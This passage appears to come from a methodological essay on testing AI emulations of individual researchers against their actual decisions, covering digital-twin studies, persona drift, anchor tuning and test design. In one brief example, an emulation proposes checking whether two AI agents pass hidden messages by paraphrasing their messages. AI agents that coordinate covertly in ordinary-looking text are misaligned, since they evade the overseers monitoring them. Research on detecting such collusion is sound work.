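answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

- The item mean is the average human answer to the question.
- The person signal is how far the person tends to be above or below the average across all questions.
- The person-by-item signal is the rest of the person's lasting difference from the average on this particular question.
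- Noise is whatever the person would not repeat on another occasion.

Suppose the researcher and her peers rate from 0 to 100 how worthwhile it is to continue the experiments on her probe's early reaction. The peers average 60 and she says 25. She usually rates such proposals 10 points lower than they do, which is the person signal. She takes off another 20 because the effect vanished on a rerun, which bothers her more than it bothers them. The last 5 points are noise; she may have been tired that day. Nobody could split a single real answer this way, but when many people answer many questions twice, a statistical model can estimate how much each part contributes to the differences between people.

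To measure whether a model captures those differences, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the person's answer *z* and the prediction *ẑ*. They then take the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations, over all pairs of a person *p* and a question *i*:

de-meaned *R*² = Corr(*z*ₚᵢ − *m*ᵢ, *ẑ*ₚᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²

Here *m*ᵢ is the item mean. A model gets no credit for predicting what people in general would say. Correct predictions score 1, but so do predictions with the right pattern of deviations at half the size, so the measure can still overstate accuracy.

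They calculated it for models that other researchers had built on four public datasets. One is *Twin-2K-500*. Another comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), in which the same participants and their twins took part in 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The other two are ANES, a US election survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments.

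| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| *Twin-2K-500* | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model every time, and de-meaned *R*² ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. The models still used some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues gave each participant in the 19 studies someone else's predictions, de-meaned *R*² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% in 10,000 reshuffles. Reshuffling leaves the averages unchanged, which is why Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment while revealing little about which people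 differ from it.

#### How much of a person a model could predict

Low values would be unavoidable if people answered mostly at random. Ahn and colleagues could check whether they did, because participants in *Twin-2K-500* answered some questions twice. Lasting differences made up 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean. Of that, 54.8 percentage points were person-by-item signal and only 6.4 were person signal. The remaining 38.8% was noise.

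So most of what is predictable about a person, beyond what is true of everyone, is specific to particular questions. A general description ("sceptical, cautious, dislikes large models") mainly helps with the person signal. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about 10% of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

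Those percentages make the twins look somewhat worse than they were, because squaring a correlation shrinks small values proportionally more than large ones. The gap is still large without squaring, with a correlation of 0.23 between the twins' predicted deviations and the real ones, and 0.61 between people's two sets of answers.

Richer descriptions helped only a little. In the 19 studies, de-meaned *R*² was 0.10% with no persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. Missing information only partly explains the low scores, since a simple statistical model using the same records reached 9.00%, and 15.35% in *Twin-2K-500*. However, that model also learned from other people's answers to the question it was predicting, which a developer won't have for a new research problem.

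The results also depended heavily on the question. On ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of person-by-item signal. On the other 29 questions they recovered 0.4 points, even though people's answers to those questions contained nearly as much of this signal. A test made of questions close to the person's record can therefore make the emulation look much better than it is.

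#### More variety without a better match

Twins usually differ from each other less than people do, so greater variety can be mistaken for progress. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, and Ahn and colleagues later compared the tuned model with the untuned version. The typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. The twins had become more varied but less like the people they represented. The gap between the model's average answers and the human averages also grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. For a separate fine-tuned model in *Twin-2K-500*, the recovered signal fell from 5.67 points to 0.52.

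An emulated researcher could go wrong in the same way. After fine-tuning, it might start making bold, unusual recommendations. Colleagues could easily take these as a sign that it had finally captured the real researcher, but they only support that conclusion if she would have made the same ones.

Fine-tuning sometimes helps. Park and colleagues used it to raise an open model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, but they trained the model on other participants' answers to the same questions they used in the test. Such gains may not carry over to new questions. One version of the SocSci210 models reached a de-meaned *R*² of 7.57% on the studies in its training data but 0.73% on studies it hadn't seen, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77%. Most of an emulated researcher's work would involve problems outside its training data.

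### How favourable results can also be right

Park and colleagues' emulations beat the most common answer by a wide margin. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and tests it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes, work, family and religion in the US:

| Prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Emulation from demographics | 60.4% |
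| Emulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Emulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% |

The best emulations closed about two thirds of the gap between the score from guessing the most common answer and the retest ceiling. They also agreed with the person more often (73%) than with a model that had no information about the person (64%). Emulations built from demographics agreed with the person less often (61%) than with that model (75%). This is good evidence that a rich record can make an emulation specific to a person. Several of the researchers have a stake in companies that simulate people (Simile and Prior Foundry), though they collected the data before either company existed.

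Voice contributed little to the predictions, even though two hours of conversation would capture plenty of it. When Park and colleagues reduced the interviews to bullet points, which kept what people said but removed how they said it, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. An anchor evidently doesn't need much of a person's style to predict their answers.

Peng and colleagues' results look much worse. Over 164 outcomes, twins with a full record had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for demographics alone, 0.734 for no persona and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' and participants' answers, computed for each outcome, averaged only 0.197. This was higher than with demographics alone (0.145), even though accuracy was practically the same.

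That combination is possible because correlation depends on whether the twins' answers put people in the right order, while accuracy depends on how close each answer is to the person's own. Suppose two people rate themselves 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they put the two people in the right order. An emulation that always rates its researcher's projects one point too high could be very useful for ranking them but misleading about whether any is worth funding.

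The two studies' results differ partly because they measured agreement differently. According to Peng and colleagues, the high correlations that Park's team originally reported were calculated across questions within each participant. A model can score well on such a correlation by predicting which questions get high answers from everybody. But the table lists the accuracy figures beside the accuracy of guessing the most common answer, so this can't explain the whole difference.

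A better explanation is how close the test questions were to the record. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The surveys contained many other questions about attitudes. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about topics the participants' records didn't cover. Kinzinger and Hartmann's results also fit this explanation. Their test questions came from the same household survey as the records, and their best correlation, also calculated separately for each question, was 0.590. Ahn and colleagues' twins likewise did best on questions about policies.

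Park and colleagues' data show a similar failure. Their participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The best-informed emulations predicted these choices with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Participants repeated their own choices with an error of 0.21. Interviews and surveys reduced the error on attitudes but not on these choices. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when incentives differ.

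The emulations in both studies also behaved more rationally than people. In *Twin-2K-500*, 98.8% of emulations gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, compared with about 10% of participants, and 4% refused a hypothetical vaccine, compared with about 45% of participants. An emulation of a researcher might similarly make the textbook decision when the researcher has her own reasons to do something else.

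All of these participants were members of the general public, and most of the questions had little to do with their work. A researcher's notes contain far more information about her field than a survey does about its respondents, which should help in predicting her decisions. But researchers in one subfield probably agree with each other more than random adults do, so their most common answer may be harder to beat. The studies can't show which effect is larger. The economic games are one more reason to test decisions instead of stated opinions.

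### An example with sixty decisions

De-meaned *R*² pools many people's answers, so a developer with one emulation can't calculate it in the same form. Atypical items serve the same purpose, with the peer baseline replacing the item mean. By definition, the peer baseline never matches the person on an atypical item.

In this invented example, the researcher who builds lie-detecting probes makes 60 choices, each between two options. Five weeks later she repeats 51 of them. Her peers' most common answer matches hers on 42, which leaves 18 atypical items. The developer tests two anchor settings:

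| | All 60 | 42 items where peers agree with her | 18 atypical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own retest | 51 (85%) | 39 | 12 |
| Peer baseline | 42 (70%) | 42 | 0 |
| Setting A | 43 (72%) | 38 | 5 |
| Setting B | 42 (70%) | 40 | 2 |

The two settings have almost the same raw accuracy. If the developer divides by the retest figure, as published studies often do, setting A reaches 84% and setting B 82%. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because the peer baseline, which uses no information about her, also reaches 82% after the same division.

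The settings differ more clearly on the atypical items. Setting A matches her on 28% of these 18 items and setting B on 11%. But setting A makes two more errors on the other items, where she would choose what everyone else does. If the developer wants her particular judgement, setting A is probably better, although 18 items are too few to be sure.

The atypical items shouldn't be the only criterion. With two options per question, an emulation that always contradicted the peers would match her on all 18 atypical items and be wrong on the other 42 questions. The test should also check whether an emulation departs from the peers on the same questions she does. Setting A departs from them on nine questions and agrees with her on five of those. If the nine departures had fallen at random among the 60 questions, an average of 2.7 would have agreed with her, and five or more would have done so about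 8% of the time. Setting B departs on four questions and agrees with her on two of them.

It also helps to count how often each setting agrees with the peers. The emulation gives the peers' answer 51 times under setting A and 56 times under setting B, while the researcher gives it 42 times. Both versions of the emulation are closer to her colleagues than to her, just as the twins given only demographics were closer to a generic model than to the person.

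On the retest, she repeated 93% of her choices where she agreed with her peers but only 67% (12 of 18) where she didn't, so Setting A's five matches should be compared with 12 rather than 18. Some drop is likely in any real test, because atypical answers can be momentary slips. A developer with enough questions could keep only the atypical choices that she made both times.

The retest ceiling is also only a practical limit. Suppose she has a usual answer to every question and gives it with the same probability *q* each time. Her two answers to a question then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If that equals 0.85, *q* is about 0.92, and an emulation that always gave her usual answer would match about 55 of her first 60 choices, four more than she matched herself on the retest. An emulation that scores slightly above the retest figure may therefore be legitimate, but one that scores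 far above it has probably had access to her answers.

### Building questions from a corpus

Sometimes the person can't take part, perhaps because they have died or have no time. The developer then has to find decisions in what the person left behind. Gulaya, for example, used 14 autobiographies by people ranging from Saint Augustine to the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša, and split each book in half. One half supplied the anchor material, including a roughly 5,000-word description of how the person reasons, and the other supplied situations and the person's recorded responses to them.

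A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted how the person would respond to each situation. Five judge models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, compared each prediction with the passage in the hidden half and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a refusal or an answer about the wrong person, 2 a wrong prediction, 3 the right area but the wrong outcome, 4 the right general direction, and 5 the specific outcome.

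Any structured description might help a model give better answers, so Gulaya added a wrong-person control, which gives the model someone else's description. Compared with no description, the average scores changed as follows:

- The right person's description raised them by 0.35 points.
- A randomly chosen person's description raised them by 0.15 points.
- The description of a person chosen to be a bad match lowered them by 0.25 points.

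The measured advantage of the right description depends heavily on which wrong person's description it is compared with. The advantage is 0.60 points over the bad match but only 0.20 over a random description. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much having the right person matters.

Even that may partly reflect fewer refusals and hedges rather than better predictions. A model that stops refusing and makes a wrong prediction raises its score from 1 to 2, and 93% of the lowest scores were refusals. When the model had the right description and all the facts extracted from the text, the share of hedging answers fell from 41.2% to 0.4%. With the badly matched description, the model hedged or pointed out the mismatch in 60.6% of answers, which could explain much of the drop in that condition. An emulation that has to name one option can't gain points by refusing or hedging less.

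Gulaya also has a commercial stake in the pipeline, being affiliated with Base Layer, whose memory system is one of the five the study compares. The study's figures are less favourable to the description than its summary suggests. For the nine subjects the model knew least about, the description alone raised scores by 0.68 points, while the unprocessed half of the book raised them by 0.91. The description's main advantage was that it took up about one twenty-fifth of the space.

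For a researcher, a developer could adapt the method like this:

1. Choose a cut-off date. Earlier material can go into the anchor, and later material is only for the test. A random split would let the emulation read about the consequences of decisions it is supposed to predict.
2. Search the later material for choices, such as an abandoned branch of code, a rejected collaboration or a message saying that a result isn't worth another week.
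3. Write up each situation as for the matched-history probe, and leave out her reasons as well as the outcome.
4. Have a colleague who doesn't know what she did list the realistic options. If her choice isn't among them, add it in the same style, so that its wording doesn't give it away.
5. Have peers answer the questions, and drop any case that they recognise.
6. Run the emulation twice, once with her anchor and once with an anchor made from a close colleague's papers and notes.

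Using a close colleague's notes makes the wrong-person control stricter than using a random person's writing, because nearly any AI researcher's notes would predict her choices better than Saint Augustine's autobiography. If her colleague's notes predict her choices as well as her own notes do, the anchor is supplying the habits of the field and nothing specific to her.

Such a test has no retest ceiling, because nobody can ask her again. The peers can answer twice, which gives a rough idea of how repeatable these decisions are, but she may have been more or less consistent than they are. The record might also contain a few decisions she faced twice in nearly the same form. It will certainly leave out many of her decisions, since people tend to write down the choices they had to justify. A score from this test describes her documented decisions and may be too high or too low for the routine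 ones.

An emulation may not be able to use a person's writing, even when there is a lot of it. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. They compared the results with the person's real scores, the models' answers without the posts, and values drawn from the general population's scores. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the error.

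The average error also did not show where the models failed. They did best on people who scored near the middle of a trait. For people with very high or very low scores, they often stayed close to the middle, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. An emulation with this pattern would look acceptable on most questions and fail on the ones where the person is unusual, which is another reason to report atypical items separately.

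GPT-4 did better when it received the person's trait scores directly, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So at least for that model, part of the difficulty was inferring the traits from the posts. Park and colleagues had more success with emulations built from interviews, which predicted the same five traits with a correlation of 0.83. Opus 5.5 is much stronger than the four models Di Cursi and colleagues tested, but the interviewer also asked people about their lives and followed up on their answers, while Facebook users write about whatever they like. If the researcher is available for even an afternoon, asking her how she made a few past decisions may add more to the anchor than another hundred pages of her papers.

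## Choosing anchor settings

With a set of the researcher's own decisions in hand, a developer can choose anchor settings by how often the emulation makes the same ones:

1. List the candidate settings before running any of them, and keep the list short. Include the model with no anchor, and with a placebo anchor that has the same length and format as the real one but contains nothing about the researcher.
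2. Divide the decisions into a tuning set and a sealed set. Decisions from the same project belong in the same set, because the answer to one can give away the answer to another.
3. Run every candidate on the tuning set, asking each question both early and late in a long session.
4. Discard any candidate whose consistency score falls below a minimum.
5. Of those that remain, keep the one that most often chooses as she did, looking at atypical items separately.
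6. Run that candidate once on the sealed set, next to the setting currently in use. Before doing so, write down what result would justify switching.

### Where in a session to ask

Asking a question can change a session, since the model reads its own answer from then on. *ContextEcho* avoids this by copying the session at a chosen point, asking the question in the copy and then deleting the copy. The original session continues unaffected, so a developer can ask about the same decision at a dozen points without one answer affecting the next. *Persistent Personas?* uses a method that takes less compute. It cuts finished dialogues of over 100 rounds at evenly spaced points and puts each piece before every test question.

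The evidence on when drift begins is mixed, so questions belong at both the start and the end of a session. Across the 57 real working sessions in *ContextEcho*, most of them coding, the default assistant persona had already shifted by the first tenth of the session, and the shift then shrank slightly. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3 over 169 compactions.

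*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) found a different pattern in 449 sessions with assistants for older adults. In conversations about physical wellness, drift affected 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of the session and 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. The coding study mostly measured whether an assistant had started to express personal preferences, while the care study measured departures from the assistant's function, boundaries or procedure. An emulated researcher could plausibly show either pattern.

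The kind of session matters too. The characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded faster when users gave them tasks, such as planning a trip, than when users interviewed them about themselves. They also became more like the same model with no persona, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41% from the start to the end of the dialogues. The characters faded less in larger models, and current models may do better than these 2025 ones, but research sessions consist almost entirely of tasks.

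Questions late in a session should ask for a choice, because choices may keep changing after opinions have settled. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds of conversation about safety requests and moral dilemmas. For GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, most of the change in stated positions came early, while the models' actions changed much more as the conversation went on. A changed choice isn't always a fault, though, because the researcher might also change her mind if the session contains new evidence against her favourite method. Either the session's material should be irrelevant to the test question, or she should read it before she answers.

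Testing an emulation only just after reminders can overstate how well it holds up. Leins and colleagues simulated students with ADHD in conversations of 28 turns, and four judge models rated the students' symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. When the software inserted three reminders at fixed points, the ratings hardly changed over the stretches that included one (−0.55 with a short reminder, +0.82 with the full persona text) and fell by about five points over the others. Those other stretches include the steep decline at the start, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, about half the test questions should come just before a reminder is due, so that the developer doesn't see the emulation only at its best.

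The message immediately before the question may matter even more. *The Assistant Axis* measures how close a model's internal state is to its default assistant persona. The user's latest message predicted this closeness well (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted its change from the previous turn poorly (0.10). Technical questions, bounded tasks and editing requests kept models close to the default. An emulated researcher therefore probably faces the strongest pull towards the generic assistant during routine technical work, though this is only an inference, because the models tested had no other persona to maintain. Some test questions should follow a request to fix a script or tidy a paragraph.

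If the emulation works mainly with other AI agents, the test sessions should include them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links persona drift to models' tendency to converge on the character that training reinforced most when no human takes part.

### A minimum score instead of a maximum

A consistency score is good at detecting an emulation that contradicts its persona description or has reverted to a generic assistant. Such an emulation isn't worth the researcher's time, and software can easily reject it by requiring a minimum score. Above that minimum, a higher score should not count in a setting's favor.

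A sensible minimum score lies between the unanchored model's score and that of the person's own unseen writing. In the earlier invented example, the researcher's passages had classifier scores between 0.48 and 0.88, with a median of 0.72. The developer might require an average of 0.70 from the emulation's late answers, since an average over the whole session could hide a reversion near the end. An average above 0.88 should prompt a check for caricature.

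The same model has to score both the person's text and the emulation's. In *ContextEcho*, judges from five model families disagreed about whether the average shift was positive, although they broadly agreed on which models shifted most. *Stable Personas* (2026) points out that models have the persona text in context when they describe themselves, so the scores should come from ordinary replies instead.

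#### Reversion that ordinary replies hide

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* investigates an always-on agent called Paul that began referring to Paul as someone else. The software supplied the persona when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model could still read everything Paul had said in the conversation history.

A missing persona can look like a weak anchor, but raising the anchor strength won't help if the software never sends the persona to the model. In a reconstruction with automated check-ins before the user's message, 37 of 40 sessions failed when the software left the persona out, and none of 20 failed when it supplied the persona every time. In a variant where the user didn't address Paul by name, ten sessions without the persona seemed normal, but when asked whom the user was talking to, all ten agents identified themselves as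 Claude, the underlying model. A developer should therefore ask that question in a copy of the session and log what the software sends to the model.

An identity question isn't enough either. In *ContextEcho*, answers about identity stayed close to the default while expressed preferences changed.

#### When an anchor corrects towards the score

The most effective method Leins and colleagues tested shows why a good score should be only a minimum requirement. A monitoring model compared the simulated student's current ratings on 18 symptoms with the ratings at the first checkpoint, then wrote a short instruction to correct the differences. This slowed the decline by 87%, compared with 35 to 38% for repeating the whole persona and 22 to 27% for a short reminder.

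But the instructions were based on the same 18 ratings that determined the result, so some of the advantage may come from telling the model which symptoms to display. The target was also the emulation's own early behaviour. *SPASM* (2026) similarly measures drift as the embedding distance between a persona's later answers and its answers before the conversation. An emulation of the researcher could score perfectly on either measure by making the same wrong choice throughout.

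The candidates include a placebo because a large improvement in the score may not come from the persona. *ContextEcho* describes an anchor of about 78 tokens (word fragments) that reminds the model it is an AI assistant and shows it an output format. The anchor raised scores almost to the maximum for nearly all the models tested. But on four other formatting tasks, a placebo with the same structure worked just as well.

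#### A floor inside the anchor

An anchor can also apply a minimum directly. Ordinary activation steering acts all the time, but the activation capping in *The Assistant Axis* intervenes only when the model's internal state falls below a threshold:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the internal state at one layer of the model, *v* is the direction of the default assistant, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is how far the state extends in that direction, and *τ* is the threshold. If ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is at or above *τ*, the minimum is 0 and *h* doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ to *τ*.

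The researchers tried different thresholds and layers, and compared the reduction in harmful answers with performance on four capability benchmarks. The best setting reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance. The paper tests only the assistant persona. A developer could try the same method with a direction for a particular researcher, using her decisions instead of the benchmarks.

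### Five strengths of the same anchor

These invented figures give, for each of five anchor strengths, the average in-character score of late answers and the share of atypical items on which the emulation makes the same choice as the researcher did. They stand for the true long-run values, which a real developer could only estimate. All five settings do equally well on the other items.

| Anchor strength | In-character score | Match on atypical items | Criterion that picks it |
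|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | None; it fails the minimum of 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.30 | Score closest to her own median of 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.31 | Highest match, with or without the minimum; ties for highest average of score and match |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.24 | Ties for highest average of score and match |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.15 | Highest score |

The score and the match rise together up to strength 3, so a developer who tried only the first three settings might conclude that the score was a reliable guide. Above strength 3, the score keeps rising while the match falls to half its peak. Averaging the two doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how widely each varies. Here, strengths 3 and 4 have the same average, even though strength 4 matches her seven percentage points less often.

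Strength 3 has the highest match, but separating 30% from 31% would take about 33,000 atypical items per setting, which is out of reach. The developer might as well choose between strengths 2 and 3 on other grounds. Strength 2 is safer, because an average of 0.88 equals the highest score of any of her own forty passages.

### How many decisions are enough

In the earlier example with sixty choices, setting A matched the researcher on 5 of 18 atypical items and setting B matched on 2. The true match rates compatible with these results range from 12.5% to 50.9% for setting A and from 3.1% to 32.8% for setting B (95% Wilson intervals). With such a small sample, the data can't establish that A is better.

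For a comparison of two true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with different questions for each setting, the number of atypical items needed per setting is about

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 28% and 11%, *n* is about 85.

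Pairing reduces this number. Both settings answer the same questions, and the developer counts only those on which exactly one of them matches her. If *d* is the share of such questions and *δ* is the difference between the two rates, the requirement becomes

*n* = [1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²

The more the two settings succeed on the same questions, the smaller *d* is and the fewer questions the developer needs. The last column assumes that 30% of the researcher's decisions are atypical, as in the earlier example:

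| Design | Atypical items in total | Decisions she has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each setting | 170 | about 570 |
| Same questions, successes unrelated (*d* = 0.33) | 87 | about 290 |
| Same questions, successes mostly shared (*d* = 0.23) | 60 | about 200 |
| Same questions, B succeeds only where A does (*d* = 0.17) | 44 | about 150 |

Pairing is easy because an emulation can answer every question under every setting, but it can't make up for a very small sample. In the sixty-choice example, even if both of setting B's matches were among setting A's five, the settings would differ on only three questions. All three would favour A, but if neither setting were better, all three would favour the same setting a quarter of the time by chance.

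Asking each question at several points in a session doesn't enlarge the sample much either. A test that asks about eighteen decisions three times each still covers only eighteen decisions, so the developer should combine the three answers for each decision before comparing settings.

Even a small test is much better than none. Suppose the developer tries the five anchor strengths on 18 atypical items, keeps the one that succeeds most often and breaks ties at random. If successes are independent across settings, the developer will pick strength 2 or 3 about 72% of the time, strength 1 or 4 about 26% and strength 5 about 2%. A developer who instead picks the setting with the highest in-character score will choose strength 5 every time.

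### Why a decision test wears out

A developer who keeps tuning to the decision test runs into the same problem that made the consistency score unreliable, because the highest-scoring setting may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose every setting truly matches the researcher on 25% of atypical items. With 18 items, the best of five settings will appear to match her on about 37%, and the best of twenty on about 45%. With 85 items, the best of twenty will still appear to match her on about 34%. These gains come from luck, so the chosen setting would average 25% on new questions.

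Editing the anchor to fix wrong answers can do more damage than choosing among settings. The developer might notice that the emulation missed the question about quoted lies and add a note that the researcher likes to test probes on quotations. The emulation will then pass that question, but the note may lead it to recommend quotations where she would want something else. After a few rounds of this, the tuning set measures little more than how many of its answers the developer has written into the anchor.

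The sealed set protects against this only if the developer uses it once. A developer who fails, adjusts the anchor and tries again has turned it into a second tuning set. The developer should also test just one finalist on it.

Limiting the number of candidate settings and testing them in order of strength also help. Neighbouring strengths should behave similarly, so if strength 4 does far better than both 3 and 5, luck is a likely explanation.

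Questions need rotation because any fixed set becomes a less reliable test with reuse. The researcher keeps making new decisions, and each one can go into the next sealed set if she records it before seeing the emulation's choice. The used sealed set becomes the next tuning set, and the oldest tuning questions can move into the anchor, which gives the emulation some of the information the test had withheld.

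### What the test costs

An obvious objection is that hardly anyone will spend the time this takes. At ten minutes per decision, 290 decisions take the researcher about 48 hours, not counting the retest or the time her peers spend answering questions. If she had that much time to spare, she could advise her colleagues directly.

The objection holds against testing every small difference between settings. But comparing two settings doesn't require most of those decisions, because questions on which both make the same choice don't show which is better. The developer can collect a few hundred situations from project records, run both settings on all of them, and ask her only about those where their choices differ. If each question has two options and the better setting is right on three quarters of them, a test with 40 such questions will detect the difference about 90% of the time. Answering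 them takes her less than seven hours, and she shouldn't know which setting made which choice. The result only ranks the two settings. To find out how often either one matches her overall, she would also have to answer a random sample of the questions on which they agree.

Another way to save her time would be to let a second emulation predict her answers. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest this won't work well. They used a limited number of human answers to correct the errors in digital twins' answers. The correction could reduce average error, but it often produced no stable gain in precision, because the twins had little information about how individuals differed.

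The easiest source is the record of decisions she makes anyway, as in the matched-history probe. Writing down a sentence at the time ("stopping this, the effect vanished on the rerun") takes less than a minute, although someone also has to save the material she was looking at. If nobody has time for this, the emulation may be useful for rehearsing a conversation with her, but the developer has no basis for presenting its recommendations as hers.

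### Reading the score and the decisions together

The table applies both to changes in settings and to changes from early to late in a session. "Flat" means any change too small for the test to distinguish from chance, so a larger test may move a result into another row.

| Score | Decision match | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The anchor supplies material that was missing | Try the next strength up, then confirm the finalist on the sealed set |
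| Rising | Flat | The anchor changes wording but few choices | Run the persona-removal test on the atypical items |
| Rising | Falling | Caricature, or style samples taking space from her notes | Compare the score with her own passages; replace some papers with lab notes |
| Flat | Rising | Better access to her reasons, or leaked answers | Search the anchor and retrieval index for the test decisions |
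| Flat | Flat | The anchor isn't reaching the model, or the model's default decides | Read the log of what the model received; compare with the placebo and with no anchor |
| Flat | Falling | The session's content has changed its choices but not its voice | Ask the same questions in a fresh session; check which notes the software retrieved |
| Falling | Rising | Less caricature, or a change of mind she would share | Read the lowest-scoring answers; ask her about the new evidence |
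| Falling | Flat | The voice is fading, but the default makes the same choices | Look at the atypical items alone |
| Falling | Falling | Reversion to the default assistant | Ask the emulation who is speaking; restore the persona text and rerun |

A high score that stays flat, like the interview scores in the story replays by Zhang and colleagues, is especially easy to mistake for success.

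## Judging answers to problems the person never worked on

The tests so far use decisions the researcher has made, or new ones close to her own projects. But much of the appeal of emulating her lies in problems she hasn't reached. Suppose a colleague asks the emulation how to find out whether two AI agents are passing hidden messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. She builds probes for lies and has never written about hidden messages. The emulation answers:

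> It's a lovely demo, but I don't believe it yet. We could try to disprove it by having a third model paraphrase every message. If the agents still coordinate, the code isn't in the wording, and the result becomes interesting.

The advice is reasonable and sounds like her. But many competent models would suggest paraphrasing, and nothing on record shows whether she would. If she had worked on this problem, a colleague with doubts could look up what she did. Since she hadn't, the colleague has little to check except the voice, and may be tempted to treat it as evidence. A consistency score has the same limitation, because it compares the answer with what she wrote about other problems.

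Restricting the emulation to what she has already written would defeat its purpose. Eric Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma built a replica of him called e-Schwitz. As Schwitzgebel (2025) describes in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Sharma argues that a replica perfectly faithful to its corpus could only quote it, while one with too much novelty would be random or generic. New problems require some novelty, and the corpus can't show whether the emulation's novelty is the right kind.

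### The Dennett experiment

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether readers could tell a philosopher's answers from a model's. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, which make up most of his philosophical work. Dennett answered ten questions, and the researchers then collected four answers to each question from the model, without picking the best ones. Readers had to find Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

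The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected about 80%. An expert who recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time and otherwise guessed would also score 51%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and the 98 ordinary participants scored near chance. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* cautions that this was not a Turing test. Readers judged single short answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, which would have given the experts much more evidence.

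GPT-3 is several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. The results from one question remain more useful. Asked whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs, Dennett answered that today's smart machines have none, because they aren't autonomous agents. One of the model's answers was that some robots already have beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts attributed that answer to Dennett, and only five chose his own.

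According to Schwitzgebel, the experts had good reasons. For most of his career, Dennett held that an entity has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is an effective way to predict its behaviour, and he explicitly included chess machines. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but those writings are a small part of his work. The model reproduced the position he had published most often, which was no longer the one he gave when asked. If the question had been whether to fund a project on robot beliefs, the more convincing text might well have recommended the wrong decision.

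So if readers can't tell the texts apart, that doesn't show that the model would decide as Dennett would. One convincing answer out of four is also enough to mislead them, even if the other three are poor. Recognising the real answer doesn't show that the model decided differently, either, because readers could rely on clues of style, such as the first names "Dave" and "Jerry" for fellow philosophers. A model could miss those while agreeing with Dennett completely. Schwitzgebel thinks the model captured Dennett's content better than his style.

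### Newer emulations of scholars

More recent emulations produce much better work, but their tests often measure something other than the person's choices. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) used only the publications of two humanities and social science scholars to build bots of them. They extracted each scholar's habits of reasoning, such as which distinctions the scholar treats as decisive and which plausible moves they reject, and turned these habits into instructions for a general-purpose model. The bots then reviewed papers, supervised students, wrote lectures and debated each other.

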